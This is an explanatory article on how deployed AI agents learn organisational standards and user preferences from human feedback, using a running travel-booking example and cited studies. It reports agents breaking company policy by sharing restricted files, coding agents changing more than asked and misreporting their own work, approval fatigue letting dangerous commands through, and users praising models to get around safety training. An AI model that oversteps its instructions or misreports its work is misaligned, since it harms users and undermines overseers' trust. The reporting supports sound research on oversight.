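# Human feedback during the early deployment of AI agents

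## What an agent still has to learn once it is deployed

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as calling software tools, editing files or buying goods, as well as by writing text. Most current agents have a large language model at their core. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2025) uses air travel to show how an agent differs from a language model alone: the model can explain how to book a flight, whereas an agent can go to the airline's website, fill in the forms and complete the purchase. An agent that generally books flights well may still do it badly for a particular office, because it doesn't yet know the office's rules or the travellers' habits. Early deployment is the first period of real use in a new environment or with a new user, while the agent is still learning these things. One way it can learn them is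 from human feedback, meaning any human reaction to the agent's work that can change its later behaviour.

Suppose a firm gives its employees an agent that books their travel. The agent reads airline sites reliably and rarely gets a date wrong. Dana, who works in the London office, asks it for a flight to Madrid, where she has a meeting late the next afternoon. The agent finds a 06:40 departure for £140 and a 10:15 departure for £230, and buys the cheaper ticket. But the firm requires tickets that the traveller can change, up to a limit of £250 for short flights. The £140 ticket allows no changes, and Dana hates early flights.

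The rule about changeable tickets is an expected standard, which is a requirement that an organisation sets for everyone's work and that an observer can use to judge an action right or wrong. Dana's dislike of early flights is a user preference, which is what one person wants when several actions would meet the standard. The agent should believe Dana about when she likes to fly, but she cannot raise the fare limit by complaining about it. The agent should also apply the ticket rule to every employee but not assume that others share Dana's preference, since a colleague with small children might want the 06:40 because it gets him home the same night. When a preference conflicts with a standard, the standard takes priority. If the 10:15 had cost £280, the agent would have needed someone's permission to buy it, however much Dana wanted it.

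Standards and preferences are not always easy to tell apart. If Dana's manager remarks that people shouldn't fly out the night before a meeting, the agent can't tell from the remark alone whether this is a team rule or his own preference. It helps to ask where the requirement comes from. IBM's *What are AI agents?* lists three influences on an agent's behaviour: the developers who design and train it, the team that deploys it, and the user who gives it goals. Roughly, standards come from the deploying organisation and preferences from the user. The developers do most of the training but usually don't know either.

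### Why general training supplies neither

An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. In current agents, the policy is stored mostly in a model's weights, the internal numbers that change only through training. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is the standard way to train on people's judgements, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes its stages. Annotators pick the response they prefer from each pair, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its responses higher scores. The score is the reward, a number that rates an action or outcome and that training is meant to raise.

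*Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the usual procedure as fitting one reward model to everyone's pooled judgements. Maximising that model's reward can override a minority's preferences. Suppose a hundred annotators compare the two Madrid flights without seeing any firm's rules, and sixty choose the cheap early one. The Bradley–Terry model, the common statistical model for such comparisons, takes the probability that a person prefers A to B to be 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two options. A probability of 0.6 means that the early flight's reward is higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A policy that maximises this reward picks the early flight every time, for the forty as well as the sixty. An agent can depart from the average once someone tells it what a particular user wants, but training on pooled judgements doesn't give it that information.

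Raj (2026) provides some evidence for this worry in *PEBS*, arguing that a pooled reward model fits an average rater who matches no individual annotator. Using scores from 0 to 100 that 1,394 people had given to model responses, Raj estimated each person's baseline and how widely they spread their scores, pulling noisier estimates further towards the population average. The typical error in predicting a person's scores fell from 25.52 points to 23.33, or 8.58%. This is a modest gain from a single-author workshop paper, and it concerns how people use a rating scale, which is narrower than what they want. The correction did not change the accuracy of predicting which of two responses a person preferred. A side result is more useful here. Raj checked whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English accounted for the individual differences, and found only a small effect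 of gender on the baseline. If tastes in travel behave similarly, an agent will learn little about Dana's preferences from her personnel file.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, leaves open whether training should target average utility, a subgroup's utility, an individual's utility, or some robust aggregate of these. None of these targets would supply the standard the firm expects, because none of the annotators has seen the firm's travel rules.

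*AdaptArena* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 480 web tasks that left out something about the user, such as a request for a journey time that didn't mention that the user cycles. The models succeeded on 7% to 9% of tasks with no information about the user, and on 41% to 83% when given the one preference that mattered. The first figures are low partly by design, since the researchers checked that each task was ambiguous without the user's history, and the users were invented personas. The higher figures suggest that even an agent that knows the relevant preference may fail to act on it, so not every failure comes from a lack of information about the user.

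The closest evidence on standards comes from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026). In one test case, a user asks an agent to share everything in the onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder includes a headcount-planning document that the personnel department has stored there temporarily and that only personnel staff and managers may see. The file's name does not indicate this restriction, and the agent sends it. Across 60 such risky requests and five models, the agents broke the organisation's policy in 286 of 300 runs. Their instructions told them to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, so a more cautious set-up would probably produce fewer violations. When Wu and Gong added the organisation's general rules to the instructions, violations fell to 122 of 300 runs.

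That is a large improvement, but although the agents now had the rules, they still lacked facts needed to apply them, such as which file was restricted or which contact had left. Similarly, a travel agent with a rule against unapproved hotels needs a list of the approved ones. The person who asked for the onboarding folder to go out may not have known about the document either, in which case her feedback could not have corrected the mistake. Written policies can also be flawed. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that company policies contain ambiguities and gaps, so an agent that treats the text as final can follow it and still do the wrong thing.

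### The feedback loop

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) formalises the problem, in simplified form, as follows. Let M be what the user really wants at a given moment, which the agent cannot observe, and let E be the agent's current estimate of M. The agent receives an instruction I and an observation O, such as a list of flights, and its policy π(a | I, O, E) selects an action a. The error for that round is 1 if some other action would have been best under M, and 0 otherwise. The aim is to minimise the total error over many rounds. Feedback moves E towards M, and because the policy takes E as an input, the agent's behaviour can improve while its weights stay fixed. M could also include the organisation's rules. The error measure is crude because a slightly inconvenient flight and a ruinous one both count as 1.

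In the Madrid booking, the agent buys the 06:40 ticket and Dana receives a confirmation. It shows her the time and the price, but not the 10:15 flight that the agent passed over or the conditions of the fare. She can therefore object to the hour but not to the breach of the firm's rule, and she writes back, "Ugh, that's early." The breach may go unnoticed until the meeting moves and the finance department finds that the firm has lost £140.

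Someone or something has to interpret Dana's remark before the agent can learn from it. In the system that Liang and colleagues built, a language model checks whether each remark contains anything about the user worth storing; a "thank you" doesn't change the stored preferences. Dana's remark does contain information about what she wants, but it can be read in several ways. She might want a different flight just this time. She might never want to leave before eight, or she might accept an earlier flight if it saved her enough money. Depending on the interpretation, the agent rebooks this trip, records a preference, or does both. Other reactions, such as a rating, an edit, or a direct instruction, leave more or less room for interpretation.

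Only some later bookings can show whether the change worked. If Dana next goes to Edinburgh and all the sensible trains leave after lunch, the agent could have recorded her preference wrongly, or not at all, and nobody would notice. If she gets another 06:40 flight, the agent may have stored nothing, stored the wrong thing, or stored the right thing and failed to look it up, and Dana can't tell which. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), which treats personalisation as one application of agents, describes the feedback available to them as "sparse, delayed, and ambiguous", and the feedback on the Madrid booking is all three.

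### Where a correction can be kept

A correction has to change something if it is to affect the next action. There are three places to make the change.

| Place | What changes | How long it lasts | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | The text that the model is working from | Until the conversation ends or the text drops out of the model's input | One user, on one task |
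| Memory or written rules | Notes or rules outside the model | Until someone edits or deletes them | One user, a team or the whole organisation, according to how the notes are filed |
| The weights | The model's internal numbers | Until further training alters them or the operator returns to an older version | Everyone who uses that version of the model |

The conversation is enough to rebook Madrid. It is no help next month, when Dana opens a new request and has to complain again.

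Memory here means notes kept outside the model and added to its input when they seem relevant, such as "Dana: no departures before 08:00 without asking." People can read these notes and correct mistakes in them, which *Code as Agent Harness* counts as the advantage of structured notes over records that only a machine can interpret. But the agent has to pick out the right note at the right time, which is difficult. The best model in the experiment by Shin and colleagues succeeded on 83% of tasks when it received only the relevant preference and on 68% when it received the user's whole profile and had to choose.

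Written rules do the same job for an organisation. Some are part of the model's input, like the general policies that Wu and Gong supplied, and a model may fail to act on them. The weakest of the five models still broke policy in 51 of 60 risky cases. Software outside the model can enforce other rules. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, individual users write such rules to permit particular commands, while an administrator can fix defaults for the whole organisation, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This is close to the division between preferences and standards, except that a personal permission can also create a risk for everybody else.

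Changing the weights takes further training, and the result applies to every user of the new version. That suits a lesson such as "check the fare conditions before paying", but not Dana's preference for avoiding early flights, because the same model also serves a colleague who wants them. An operator can train a separate version for one customer or one person, but then has to maintain it. Shin and colleagues regard retraining whenever the users change as costly and impractical, so their agents adapt with fixed weights.

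### What "occasional" feedback amounts to

A common recommendation is to give a new agent occasional human feedback. IBM recommends "some level of human oversight", especially in an agent's early stages in a new environment, so that the agent can compare its performance with the expected standard and adjust. This feedback is also supposed to help it adapt to user preferences. The advice is sensible but isn't a research finding, and its footnote cites a 2023 paper on a method for planning tool calls efficiently. It also assumes that the reviewer knows the standard. Dana, for example, could review all her bookings without ever teaching the agent about changeable tickets.

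She is unlikely to review every one. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. At that rate, an average user would press a button about once in four months. Users of the research assistant Asta rated fewer than 2% of its reports, according to *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026). *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found 65 explicit dislikes in a sample of 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant. The paper's explanation is that pressing the button does almost nothing for the current task and brings the user little immediate benefit. People also react by complaining or rephrasing a request, so these figures understate the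 feedback that exists, but they are a fair guide to how much people will volunteer through a form.

An organisation could instead make people approve each action before the agent takes it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of such requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone proves little. But when researchers replaced one request per session with a plainly dangerous command in a test with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since it published the study to justify replacing most approvals with an automated check. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Still, one would expect people to become less careful after approving many requests in a row. Claude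 Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, which suggests that they do pay attention to larger decisions. With experience, they also seem to move from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting when something looks odd, as Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports of an earlier Anthropic study.

Nobody judges most of an agent's actions, and silence after an action is poor evidence that it was right. The agent has to apply the few corrections it gets to many later cases, so a wrong correction can cause many errors. If Dana closely checks one booking in twenty, chosen at random, the agent will apply a mistaken note about her to an average of twenty bookings, including the one she checks, before she can object.

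## What people's reactions tell the agent

When Dana wrote "Ugh, that's early", the agent could tell that she disliked the booking but not which flight she would have preferred. Her complaint is an evaluative signal, meaning feedback on how good an action was. If she had written "Book the 10:15 instead", she would have given a directive signal, meaning feedback on what the agent should have done instead. Many reactions are a bit of both, and Dana's complaint does suggest that she wanted a later flight.

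### How much information a reaction carries

Suppose eight flights would get Dana to Madrid in time, she wants exactly one of them, and the agent has no reason to favour any. Identifying her flight takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, equivalent to three yes-or-no answers that each halve the list. If the agent books a flight at random and Dana says only "wrong", seven candidates remain, so she has supplied log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits. If she names the flight she wants, she supplies all 3 bits, nearly sixteen times as much.

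"Right" would also give the agent 3 bits, but an agent that guesses at random gets that answer only one time in eight, so a verdict on a random guess gives about 0.54 bits on average. An agent that kept guessing without repeating itself would be wrong three and a half times on average before it found the flight, and Dana would probably have booked it herself by then.

A rejection can also leave the agent less sure than before. Suppose it gives the 06:40 flight a 50% chance of being the right one and divides the rest equally among the other seven. Its uncertainty is then about 2.40 bits, and hearing "wrong" raises it to 2.81. The rejection is still useful because it removes a mistaken belief.

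This calculation assumes that Dana knows what she wants and that the agent understands what she is objecting to. It also covers only one trip. From "Book the 10:15", the agent learns which Madrid flight to book but little about Edinburgh. "Nothing before eight" might leave several Madrid flights open, but it also rules out many future bookings.

People don't always choose the most informative kind of feedback. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), 104 pairs of people each played ten games in which one player taught the other by message. Evaluative comments appeared in 63% of games, descriptions of what was desirable in 34%, and direct commands in only 6%. Teachers tended to correct specific behaviour at first and switch to evaluation as the learner's score improved. The paper explains that commands were rare because it is harder to spell out the best route in words than to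 describe what makes a route good. A user can easily name a flight, but a developer who wants a large program reorganised can't specify the right result in a sentence.

### From a button press to a takeover

A **rating** takes one click and gives only an overall verdict. A thumbs-down on the Madrid booking could refer to the hour, the price or the airline. Ratings also depend on what the person has come to expect. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes a training strategy in which people praise an imperfect action because it improves on earlier ones, then criticise the same action once the learner can do better. An agent that took the early praise to mean "right" would wrongly treat the imperfect action as correct.

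An **approval or refusal** comes before the action, so a refusal can prevent damage. Each answer takes only a moment, but the requests add up and can cause what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". The agent may then mistake a reflexive approval for consent. The answers are also predictable. At the 97% approval rate that Anthropic published, each one carries at most about 0.19 bits of information on average. For plans, 39% of which were rejected, the maximum is about 0.96 bits.

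Logs of real use also suggest that people pay more attention to plans. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their work with coding agents. Presenting a finished plan was the agent's last step in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted, but made up only 0.1% of all the agents' tool calls.

When a person **rephrases a request**, the difference between the two versions can show what the agent missed. If Dana first asks for "a flight to Madrid" and then for "a flight to Madrid that leaves after breakfast", the agent can learn that the departure time matters to her. But she might also have changed her plans, in which case there was nothing wrong with the first booking.

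A **complaint** is quicker to write but often doesn't identify the cause. It helps to distinguish rejections ("I don't want this") from failure reports ("this doesn't work"), as Baumann and colleagues do. An agent can often check a failure report, for example by running the program again, whereas a rejection depends on what the user wants.

A **correction with content** gives the agent the most information for its length. But the person has to work out what went wrong and explain it, and may get it wrong or ask for something only the firm can grant. As with "Ugh, that's early", the person also seldom says whether the correction applies to one trip or to all of them.

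An **edit** of the agent's output shows exactly what the person wanted, and an agent can learn preferences by comparing the two versions. But the person has to do part of the work, and a single edit can mix a factual correction, a matter of taste and information the person has only just learned. People may also discard work more often than they repair it. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote survived into the user's saved version of the code. Users deleted about 30% and rewrote less than 3% in place. A deletion is an evaluative signal, because it doesn't show the agent what would have been better. When the researchers checked 100 deletions by hand, 92 of the deleted passages did not reappear in the saved code in any form.

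When a person **takes over the task**, the agent can conclude that the person thought letting it continue would be worse than doing the work by hand. This reaction takes the most effort from the person, and the agent learns the right answer only if it can see what the person did. Takeovers don't necessarily follow the worst mistakes. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) found that developers took over in 5.5% of the breakdowns whose resolution was visible, but in 13.3% of those where the agent had done more than they asked. The paper attributes this difference to "undo" being easier to click than the unwanted changes are to describe.

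The remaining reaction is **silence**, which costs nothing and is the hardest to interpret.

### Recognising feedback in ordinary messages

Ratings and approvals come through buttons, but the agent has to find complaints, corrections and rephrased requests in ordinary conversation. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines how often this feedback occurs and whether a language model can detect it. The study uses two public collections of chatbot conversations. LMSYS-chat-1M comes from a site where people compare models, and WildChat comes from people who got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs.

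The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. A message could contain praise, no feedback, or one of four kinds of negative feedback: a rephrased request, a complaint, a complaint with a correction, or a request for something missing from the answer. Two of them labelled about 54 conversations independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 for praise, negative feedback or neither, and 0.60 for all six labels. Even people who had read the whole conversation sometimes disagreed about how to interpret a reaction.

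| User message | LMSYS: messages with feedback | WildChat: messages with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 | 30 of 34 |
| Third | 26 of 32 | 24 of 30 |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 | 26 of 29 |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 | 85 of 86 |

Most of this feedback was negative, and praise was rare. The reported shares of messages containing feedback are probably higher than in ordinary use. The LMSYS conversations came from an earlier study that had already found feedback in them, and satisfied users tend to leave, so long conversations are more likely to be difficult ones. The paper's own detection results also imply lower shares, from about two-thirds of messages in one table to about a quarter in another. Feedback is evidently common in long conversations, but these figures don't establish how common.

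Automatic detection of feedback worked badly. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, each conversation with definitions and worked examples. On the densely annotated set, 61.1% of the messages it flagged contained feedback (its precision), and it found 35.9% of the feedback (its recall). By the counts in the same table, about 67% of the messages contained feedback, so flagging messages at random would have given slightly better precision.

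Newer models do better, although nobody seems to have run them on the same test. Baumann and colleagues compared several models with human labels on 100 messages to coding agents. GPT-5.4 matched the labels 83% of the time on whether a message pushed back against the agent, and 74% of the time when it also had to choose the kind of pushback. Two human annotators agreed with each other 94% of the time on the simpler question. Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 check the breakdowns it first identified against the evidence, which removed 46% of them and left an estimated precision of 93%. In some of the false alarms, the model had marked something the agent did as a fault although the developer had not objected.

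Indirect reactions are harder to interpret. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) tested models on messages that conflict with something the user asked for earlier but don't mention the conflict. The models tended to follow the latest message, and when asked to classify these messages, they often chose "normal dialogue". If Dana had said that she must be home on Thursday and later asked for a Friday return, an agent like this would probably book Friday without mentioning the conflict.

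### How developers push back against coding agents

Baumann and colleagues found that users of Claude Code pushed back in roughly 46% of their messages and interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Users gave much more feedback through pushback and interruptions than Google developers gave with a rating button, which they used in 0.6% of turns, even allowing for the different users and tools.

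Much of the pushback is probably ordinary steering, so the 46% does not mean that the agent was wrong nearly half the time. Corrections include changes of mind, such as "actually, let's do X instead", and the researchers instructed the classifier to favour pushback in unclear cases where the message contained words like "wrong" or "never mind". To save money, they labelled the full dataset with a smaller model that matched the human labels on 79% of test messages. They also used a language model to grade each session for success, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50 out of 100.

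Tang and colleagues looked more closely at what had gone wrong in 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from an earlier release of SWE-chat, so the two studies are not independent. Among 16,118 breakdowns that drew an objection, the agent had violated an explicit instruction in 38%, misread what the developer wanted in 27%, and misreported its own work in 23%, with some breakdowns in more than one category. In another 27%, the cause could not be determined from the conversation. The identified causes call for different remedies. A developer's correction tells the agent something new if it has misread a request, but if it has ignored an instruction it already had, the developer can only repeat it, and storing a second copy may not help.

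Developers give similar reasons in surveys. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of the developers surveyed said they watched the agent and intervened when necessary. Their most common reasons for intervening were that it had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), that it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), and that it had changed more than they had asked (51%).

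Some evidence suggests that an agent could use these objections. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) replayed 89 recorded sessions with new agents and a simulated user, which is a language model playing the person. They told one agent to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to and told another to avoid them. The score rewarded completed goals and penalised extra messages from the user. The agent that avoided the actions won 66.3% of the comparisons, counting ties as half. This was well above chance, but the simulated user came from the same recordings as the objections. With three other designs of simulated user, the win rate was only 51% to 56%. A language model had also picked out the objections and written the instructions in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent would learn to avoid the actions unaided.

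### When praise and complaints teach the wrong lesson

Even a correctly recognised reaction can reward the wrong behaviour. For example, an employee might warmly thank a travel agent for booking an upgrade that the firm's rules forbid. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than a random sample, according to an automatic scoring tool. When they read the examples, they found users praising the model for answering improper requests that it could have refused. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to get around the model's safety training and used praise to encourage the model. This pattern partly reflects who uses that site. In WildChat, the requests that drew praise were also slightly more toxic, but they had the highest average quality, perhaps because users were praising good answers to demanding questions.

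Liu and colleagues also warn about training a model on what complaints say. They had GPT-4o-mini write two versions of new answers to requests that had led to negative feedback. For one version they gave it only the original request, and for the other they added the first answer and the user's complaint. They then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new answers, using 20,000 conversations for each version. They tested the results on MT-Bench, a set of short questions written for testing, and on WildBench, whose questions come from real users and are about five times as long, with higher scores being better on both.

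| Conversations and model | MT-Bench: request only | MT-Bench: with complaint | WildBench: request only | WildBench: with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.65 | 24.47 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 48.97 | 41.47 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Using the complaint improved three of the four scores on short questions and lowered all four on long ones, in one case by almost twenty points. One explanation in the paper, which the researchers didn't test, is that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely. The researchers also tried using only the direction of the feedback, training Vicuna to favour responses that had drawn praise and avoid those that had drawn complaints.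 Its MT-Bench score barely moved and its WildBench score fell.

These were small chatbots rather than agents, and there are other ways to turn replies into training signals. But the result is a reason for caution about training a model on complaints from its conversations.

### What silence means

Dana will say nothing about most of her bookings. She may be satisfied, may not have looked, or may have fixed the problem herself. Researchers had the same difficulty interpreting silence in the 2010s, when they had people train simple learning agents with praise and punishment. Robert Loftin and colleagues argued that the meaning of feedback depends on the trainer's strategy. Some trainers praise good actions and ignore bad ones, while others punish bad actions and ignore good ones. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that the group's algorithms, which took the strategy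 into account, learned faster than algorithms that treated feedback as a numeric reward.

What a trainer's silence tells the agent depends heavily on which actions the trainer tends to comment on. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an action is equally likely to be right or wrong. If the trainer comments on 80% of right actions and 10% of wrong ones, silence lowers the probability that the action was right to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or 18%. If the trainer instead comments on 10% of right actions and 80% of wrong ones, silence raises that probability to 82%.

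Trainers also give feedback in different ways. According to *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), Loftin and colleagues found that experience of training pets and feedback from the agent both affected people's strategies. Trainers may praise an action less as the agent gets used to doing it, and *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* recommends this because it saves effort. An agent that took the missing praise as a sign of failure would abandon behaviour it had just learned correctly.

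An organisation can partly decide in advance what silence means. In a 2015 experiment that the 2021 survey describes, Cederborg and colleagues told trainers whether the agent would interpret their silence as positive or negative. To perform well, the agent had to interpret silence the way the trainers had been told it would. A firm could similarly tell its reviewers that an unanswered booking counts as approved, but this works only if the reviewers look at the bookings.

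People often don't react to an agent's actions. In an Anthropic study reported by The Decoder, new users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. The absence of a refusal in such a session doesn't mean the user judged any particular action to be right. The agent also learns little from silence when users rarely object to its mistakes. If an agent is right 80% of the time and the user objects to only 1% of its mistakes, silence raises the probability that a given action was right from 80% to about 80.2%. If the user objected to half of the mistakes, silence would raise it to 89%.

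Logs can also omit the worst failures. SWE-chat leaves out sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely, because nobody saves the record. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if such sessions made up 20% of all sessions and each scored zero, the average success rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6. Tang and colleagues could see how only 9.3% of breakdowns ended, and they could not see when developers silently rejected the work or corrected it by hand.

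Silence is better evidence when the person goes on to use the result. Kim and colleagues infer what a user wanted from the outcomes that user implicitly accepted, which seems reasonable if the user has built further work on them. If Dana opens her itinerary and takes the flight without complaint, the agent can infer that the time was at least tolerable, but not that the ticket met the firm's rules.

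## When the agent should ask

Dana complained about the 06:40 flight after the agent had bought the ticket. The agent could have asked her first, but answering would have taken some of her time. The usual rule is that an agent should ask when the expected loss it would avoid by asking is greater than the loss from interrupting the user.

Suppose Dana loses 20 minutes to a wrong booking and one minute to a question. If the agent has a 30% chance of booking the wrong flight and her answer would cut this to 5%, asking takes one minute and saves her (0.30 − 0.05) × 20 = 5 minutes on average. If the chance of error is only 3%, even a perfect answer would save just 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 minutes, so the agent should book without asking. With perfect answers, the break-even point is a 5% chance of error, or 0.5% if she would lose 200 minutes to a mistake. An agent that asks whenever its confidence drops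 below one fixed level will therefore ask too often about small matters or too rarely about large ones.

### What a question is worth

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the rule in a general form. Let b(θ) be the agent's estimate of the probability that the user wants θ, and let U(θ, a) be the value of action a to a user who wants θ. If the agent acts at once, it can expect V(b) = max_a Σ_θ b(θ)U(θ, a), the value of the best action on its present estimate. A question q could bring various answers y, each of which would change the estimate to some b_y. The value of the question is

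VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b).

The agent asks the question with the highest VoI(q) − c, where c is the penalty for asking, as long as that difference is positive. A question has no value if every answer would lead to the same action. If the 10:15 has only one seat left, the agent gains nothing by asking whether Dana likes the window, however unsure it is of the answer.

To test the effect of stakes, Dong and colleagues mixed an animal-guessing game, where a right answer earned 1 point, with medical diagnosis, where it earned 10. With 0.01 points deducted for each question, their method scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best-tuned confidence threshold. Across all their tasks, it matched or beat the best-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. But a language model estimated the probabilities and simulated the likely answers, and the researchers supplied the point values, whereas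 an office agent isn't told how bad it would be to book the wrong flight.

The loss also depends on how easily the user can correct a mistake. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares asking now with acting and letting the user correct the result. If Dana could cancel a booking in two minutes without charge, the question that cut her risk from 30% to 5% would save only half a minute on average, and the agent should book and wait for her reaction. This works only if she notices the mistake, and she might not, because her confirmation didn't show the fare conditions. An agent can also do both, as Liang and colleagues' agent does, asking before some actions and accepting corrections afterwards.

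Questions take up a person's attention, and *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers the case where several tasks share it. An agent that searches for missing information itself leaves the person free to help with other tasks, and an agent that asks can keep working while it waits. The travel agent should look up the fare rule in the firm's policy, since Dana may not know it, and ask her only what she alone can answer.

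People also differ in how much checking they want. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) treats the frequency of confirmations as one of 14 preferences about how an agent interacts. Agents that took these preferences into account received ratings 7.6% higher on average, although the users were simulated and language models did the rating. For a new user, then, the agent also has to learn c.

A question asked at the right moment can still waste the user's time. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), models without specific training tend to ask generic, safe questions that reveal little. Dana will probably say "no" to "Do you have any other requirements?", but the answer to "Would you take a 06:40 flight to save £90?" would tell the agent which ticket to buy.

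### When the answer comes too late

An answer to an agent's question loses value as the agent builds more work on its guess. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this by removing a piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplying it partway through. For the tasks that involved calling software tools, the results below show the share that agents solved in at least one of three attempts when the missing information was the goal (what to produce) or an input (such as which data to use).

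| When the agent got the information | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the work | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An agent that doesn't know what it is supposed to produce should evidently ask almost immediately. It can wait a little longer if it is missing an input, perhaps because it can find some of the data by exploring. The samples are small, with 5 to 28 combinations of task and model for each kind of information.

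In the paper's coding tasks, late clarification still helped when the missing information was a constraint, such as a rule or a threshold. Agents solved 56% of the tasks without the constraint, 81% when they got it after 10% of the work, and 68% when they got it after 90%. These results contradict the abstract's stronger claim that any clarification after the midpoint does worse than none. Constraints are the closest thing in the experiment to an organisation's standards, so it may be worth asking about a rule even late in a task.

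### An agent that is wrong and sure of itself

All these calculations rely on the agent's own estimate of its chance of error. If it estimates 3% when the true chance is 30%, it will expect to save at most 0.6 minutes by asking, so it won't ask. Dana then loses four minutes on average, net of the minute the question would have taken. An agent that is confidently wrong never asks, and it is most confident when it has no idea that anything is missing. In Wu and Gong's test, nothing about the onboarding folder suggested to the agent that one document was restricted.

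An agent is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. Language models often aren't, but developers can measure how far off they are and adjust for it. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) did this for robots with KnowNo, a system that uses a statistical method called conformal prediction.

In one example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model lists four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. The robot acts if only one option passes a cut-off, and otherwise asks the person to choose among those that pass.

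The cut-off comes from earlier scenarios in which people have marked the right option. Ren and colleagues used 400. For each scenario, they computed a score of 1 minus the probability that the model had given to the right option. To include the right option at least 85% of the time, the basic method sorts these scores from low to high and takes the 341st (401 × 0.85, rounded up). If that score is 0.8, every option with a probability of at least 0.2 passes. A model that gives the bowls 0.5 and 0.4 then has to ask, because both pass, but it wouldn't have to if it gave them 0.9 and 0.05, because only the first would pass.

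If an overconfident model often gave the right option a low probability in the calibration scenarios, the cut-off falls, so more options pass and the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their usual model with GPT-3.5, which favoured options in certain positions on the list, the share of cases that needed help rose from 67% to 86%, but the system still met its target for choosing the right plan.

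On a real robot arm that sorted food according to a person's tastes, KnowNo completed 74% of trials against a target of 75%. Without help, the robot completed 38%. KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials, so the person had to stay close by. An uncalibrated method, tuned to plan equally well, asked at 72% of steps.

The guarantee depends on the person answering accurately and on new cases coming from the same distribution as the calibration examples. A new workplace therefore can't use examples from another firm, and somebody has to label several hundred local cases. Ren and colleagues took between an hour and a half and four hours to label 400, but their scenarios were artificial and they knew the right answers.

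The success rate is also an average, so if a tenth of trips were foreign, an agent could meet an 85% target by getting 95% of domestic trips right and every foreign trip wrong. Calibration reduces confident mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. If only one option passes and it is wrong, the agent acts without asking.

Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), which translates instructions into logical formulas for robots, consults a second language model before asking a person. It keeps the options that pass for both models and asks only if more than one remains, but two models can make the same mistake. Unlike KnowNo, the value-of-information methods take account of how serious a mistake would be, but they rely on the model's own probabilities and offer no comparable guarantee.

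### Mistakes that can't be undone

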